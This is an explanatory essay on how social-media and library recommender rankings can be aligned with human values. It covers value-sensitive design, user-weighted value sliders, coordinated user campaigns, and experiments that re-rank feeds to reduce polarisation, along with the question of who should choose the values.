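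In the empirical work, the designers check these guesses using interviews, surveys and loan records. They might learn that members don't mind the library keeping their records but would hate for a suggestion about divorce to appear while their spouse is looking at the screen. In the technical work, the designers turn such findings into features. They could leave certain shelves out of the data and give local authors a bonus in the score. They then show members a prototype, and may return to the earlier questions after seeing how members respond.

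Value-sensitive design can bring disagreement about the size of that bonus into the open, but it doesn't determine whose values should win. Suppose a reader has a 0.30 chance of borrowing a bestselling thriller and a 0.18 chance of borrowing a local novel. The local novel ranks first only if the bonus exceeds 0.12. Local authors will want a bonus that large, but many readers won't. If the library decides by vote, its 20,000 readers will outvote the 30 authors.

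A defender can reply that no engineering method should settle a political dispute, and that it is better to have the dispute before launch than after. That seems reasonable. But a library director could consult everyone, set the bonus at 0.02 and truthfully claim to have followed every step, so following the method is weak evidence that the result is fair.

### A list of 32 values

Designers who start the conceptual work from scratch may overlook some values, so Stray and colleagues compiled a list of 32 that bear on recommender systems. The list has six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. It includes privacy and accuracy, and less obvious values such as awe, tradition and environmental sustainability. They drew on four earlier lists and a workshop for about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil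 society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost everyone was based in the United States. The organisers expected that bias and added material such as African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people, but they don't claim that the list is universal.

Stray and colleagues also argue that a list of harms wouldn't be enough, because it may be impossible to avoid the bad without also defining the good. A news recommender that never promotes a false story still has to choose among thousands of true ones.

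Measurement is an open problem. Diversity, for instance, can be measured by the outlets an app offers, the opinions it offers or the opinions people read, and a change that improves one measure can leave the others unchanged. An app that shows stories from ten outlets may be showing the same news agency report ten times, and a reader who is shown a left-wing and a right-wing column may only ever open one of them. Long-term effects, such as whether readers learn more about politics, are even harder to trace to a ranking.

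### Sliders for caring and power

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let each user choose among values rather than choosing for them. They use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

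The method has three steps. First, the language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it on every value from 0 to 6. A 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value, and a 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. Next, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then multiplies, adds and sorts:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\, v_{ik}$$

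Here *v* is the score of post *i* on value *k*, and *w* is the user's weight for that value. Posts with equal scores keep the order they had in the platform's feed.

Suppose Dana gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −0.5, while Eli gives achievement 1 and power 0.5. Each gives every other value a weight of zero.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Dana's score | Eli's score |
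|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects food for a family | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A colleague announces a promotion | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| A founder boasts of crushing rivals | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

Dana sees the neighbour first and the founder last, and Eli sees them the other way round.

The formula also affects the ranking in ways neither of them chose. A bus timetable expresses no values and scores 0, so positive weights push it below almost any post that sincerely expresses a value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that their re-ranked feeds contained more of every group of values than X's feed, because value-laden posts rose in general. A score of 0 can also mean either that a post opposes a value or that it doesn't express it. A post that mocks people who give to charity gets a 0 for caring, the same as the timetable, so Dana's weight on caring can't push it any lower.

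In the first of two studies, 141 American users of X compared pairs of feeds built from their own accounts. One feed was ranked by a value that the participant held strongly, according to a questionnaire, and the other was in X's order. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7 percent for caring but only 62 percent for freedom to choose one's own actions.

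In the second study, 250 people set sliders and later tried to recognise the feed that used their settings. They were right 72.6 percent of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5 percent of the time if they had moved more than one. People would be expected to score 61.5 percent if they recognised their feed in 23 percent of trials and guessed in the rest. Moving additional sliders beyond that didn't make recognition significantly worse.

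Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a shuffled feed would also average about zero. Their comparison of the feeds' contents is more informative. X's feeds were strongest in pleasure and novelty, whereas the re-ranked ones gained most in concern for others and openness to change. But participants used the sliders for a single session, and the studies tested whether they could recognise their feed but not whether they would still want it a month later.

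### When the model misreads a post

Dana's feed also depends on GPT-4o's labels. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the model's labels for 4,562 posts with labels from at least four people per post. On the scale from 0 to 6, the model differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a typical individual differed from the other annotators' average by 1.07. So the model does about as well as a person, but a one-point error can matter. If it rates both the colleague's achievement and the founder's power at 4 instead of 5, both posts score 1.0 for Dana, and her negative weight on power no longer separates them.

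Repeatedly mislabeling some groups' posts is a more serious worry than errors that cancel out over many posts, which would do little harm. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that members of minorities who call out abuse against them by repeating it report that platforms treat their posts as hate speech. A model that labels hostility could make the same mistake, and a re-ranker would then move complaints about racism far down the feed along with the racist posts. This could happen even if the model's labels match the average annotator's, because the average can hide a group that reads the posts differently. The model also doesn't account for who is speaking, though "We look after our own" means something different from a nurses' charity than from a gang.

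### Curating a feed for someone else

People using sliders state their values in the abstract. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) instead had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 build a feed. To select participants, they gave volunteers a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would, then had them divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers chose people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it no more than one coin.

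Each participant then chose one of three invented young people (a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative) and built a feed for that person by picking and ordering posts from a set of 15. Eleven participants said trustworthiness or accuracy guided their choices, and five mentioned entertainment. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one side. On average, these feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and their top posts came from more reliable sources.

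These feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences mostly removed posts from the other side. The results may differ because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see more of, whereas these participants decided what somebody else ought to see. A person can think that an undecided 18-year-old should read both Fox News and CNN without wanting to read both themselves. The 15 posts were also chosen to be politically mixed, and this study left out people whose behaviour already matched what they said.

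Four of the 20 participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as the company and tried to keep the user on the site. The other two wanted an educational feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so stating that value wasn't enough to get the feed they wanted. A system built on stated preferences would need that information, and somebody would have to decide which sources count as reliable. Kim and colleagues used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets.

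### Controls that few people touch

Platforms already offer some controls, but one of Kim and colleagues' participants complained that they are hidden in settings. Another pointed out that people may feel liberal on some days and something else on others, so they would have to keep adjusting their feed. Stray and colleagues list designing controls that people will use as an open problem. More powerful controls may not help, since some of Kim and colleagues' participants who had all 19 value sliders felt overwhelmed.

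Low use matters because every control has a default. If 5 percent of users move a slider, the other 95 percent still get feeds ranked by the company's default weights. Laws that require an alternative feed, such as the Digital Services Act, have the same limit. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about three quarters of the participants had been using X's default feed. User control is therefore a remedy for people who care enough to use it, but most people's feeds still reflect the values the company chose.

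### Users who act together

People can use likes and comments to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some people do this in organised campaigns, for instance to promote books by authors from marginalised groups.

Fedorova and colleagues model why this can work. A collaborative filtering system looks for patterns in a table of users and items, and keeps only the strongest because its data are incomplete. Suppose nine readers like only a popular book, four like only a niche one, and each like is recorded as 1. The strength of each pattern (its *singular value*) is then the square root of the number of readers who share it, so the popular pattern has strength 3 and the niche pattern 2. If the system ignores anything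 below 2.1, it learns nothing about what the four readers want.

Now two fans of the popular book also engage with the niche one, at a level of 0.9. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to 2.2, so the system keeps it and starts recommending the niche book to the four readers who like it. The two volunteers still get the popular book, because their engagement with it is 1, which is more than 0.9. If they had gone above 1 for the niche book, the system would have classified them as niche readers and made their own recommendations worse. The campaign's volunteers therefore have to engage with the niche book enough to preserve the pattern, but not so much that their own recommendations change, which is difficult when they can't see the threshold.

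Fedorova and colleagues also used Goodreads data to simulate a campaign in which 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also engaged with ten niche titles or their authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. Real campaigns would usually be smaller.

If the company earns money from engagement, the volunteers' protest against its algorithm also raises its income, because they click more than they otherwise would. People with worse aims, such as groups that coordinate bad reviews, can use the same technique. It gives influence to the best-organised people, who may not be those the ranking treats worst.

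### Pushing hostile posts down

Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help and measure the effect on its readers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports their study of affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people in the opposing party. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and the researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as polarising if it had at least four of these features.

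An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel ten-day experiments with 1,256 participants in total. Feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then moved polarising posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it inserted such posts at random positions, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order did not change.

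| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. The change is two points on a 100-point scale, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. Chance is a less likely explanation because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. The effect on anger had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

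Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that the team kept every post in the feed because of possible concerns about censorship. But a reader who stops scrolling early won't see a post at the bottom. The choice of features also makes the ranker favour compromise as well as courtesy. Opposing cooperation with the other party is a legitimate position, and although it can't trigger the label by itself, it brings a harsh post closer to the threshold.

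### Longer trials

Two experiments published in 2026 tested alternative feeds for longer. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Americans used an engagement-based feed, a chronological one or a "diversified" one. The diversified feed lowered the ranking of posts from people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

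The engagement-based feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. It addresses the imbalance that D'Ignazi and colleagues studied, in which the most active users have the most influence over everyone's list. But it would also lower useful posts from people who post constantly, such as a reporter covering a flood. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not carry over to other networks.

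Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They chose three of the rankers through a competition. Over six months, their extension changed the feeds of 6,657 people, while another 2,729 saw the platforms' own rankings.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
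| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
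| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The effect is tiny, and because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, one could have crossed the usual threshold by chance. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Add News was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it had no detectable effect on it.

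Switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation in the Meta experiments or in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the difference between its results and Meta's to the algorithms. This is plausible, because a chronological feed still shows recent insults. The paper also argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone, partly because the extension didn't reach phones and partly because people would start writing posts to suit the ranking. They might equally learn to imitate the tone that ranks well, though.

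### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval belongs to a family of methods that reward posts for appealing to groups that usually disagree. Suppose a site has 80 left-wing readers and 20 right-wing ones. An attack on a right-wing politician pleases 90 percent of the left and 10 percent of the right, which makes 74 people. A proposal to repair the town's flood defences pleases 55 percent of the left and 50 percent of the right, which makes 54. If the site counts approvals, the attack comes first. One simple alternative is to score each post by its approval in the less favourable group:

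$$\mathrm{score} = \min(a_L, a_R)$$

where the two terms are the shares of left-wing and right-wing readers who approve. The attack now scores 0.10 and the proposal 0.50, so the order reverses. A larger group can no longer win by numbers alone.

Such a ranking favours whatever both groups can already accept. An accurate report of corruption in one party might please 85 percent of its opponents but only 20 percent of its supporters, and would rank well below the flood defences. In effect, each group gets a veto, which its members could abuse by disapproving of everything from outside the group. The ranking also depends on how the operator divides readers into groups. A post about how the police treat a small ethnic minority may be vital to that minority but win little approval from the average supporter of either party. If the operator divided readers by ethnicity instead of party, the same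 post might rank higher or lower, and the operator can't determine from approval figures which division to use.

Diverse Approval used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, rather than counting real approvals, so the model's errors about either party affected the feed. Uprank Bridging, despite its name, rated the tone of a post and not who would approve of it. A calm argument for abolishing private schools could do well under Uprank Bridging and badly under Diverse Approval.

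### The cost in engagement

Companies may resist these changes if people use their products less. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it significantly reduced time. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may still be able to benefit society without losing money. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so the extra time on X doesn't show that people were better off.

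The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes in the experiment on hostile posts, but said a larger study might find small differences. A company worried about its reputation might accept a small loss in engagement, but one that judges every change by engagement would reject it.

### Who gets to choose

A company can change its ranking faster than anyone else can. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the company had known that angry replies were spreading ragebait. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that X then multiplied its reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that Bier said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If the figure is right, this one adjustment changed users' feeds more than years of research by outsiders. But only X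 could make the change, and it can reverse it at any time. Outsiders also have no evidence of the result except Bier's statement.

Letting users choose the weights respects their differences and avoids the need to agree on a single set for everyone. It works less well for values that concern other people. A user who enjoys insults can set the sliders to show more of them, and the people insulted can't change that with their own sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits, such as letting users change how often a value appears only within a range set by the rest of the population, though somebody would have to decide how to set that range.

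Regulators can act for people who don't use the system and can bind every company at once. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes another 2026 experiment, whose researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms could hesitate to adopt feeds that threaten their business. But a government that chose the values itself could order platforms to favour "social stability" and bury its critics. It is safer for a regulator to require tests, alternatives and a remedy for proven harms than to specify which opinions should rank higher, though the two are hard to separate when the harm is something like polarisation.

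The last option is to ask a group of ordinary people to deliberate, which Stray and colleagues mention as one way to find out what stakeholders want. The library could invite 50 residents, chosen by lot, to hear from readers and local authors and to try the app with bonuses of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.20 before they vote. The residents would know more than survey respondents and have less to gain than the director or the local authors. This would be much harder for a global platform, because users in Texas and Jakarta may share little except the app. Someone also has to choose the options and the speakers, and the vote has no effect unless whoever runs the ranking agrees to follow it.
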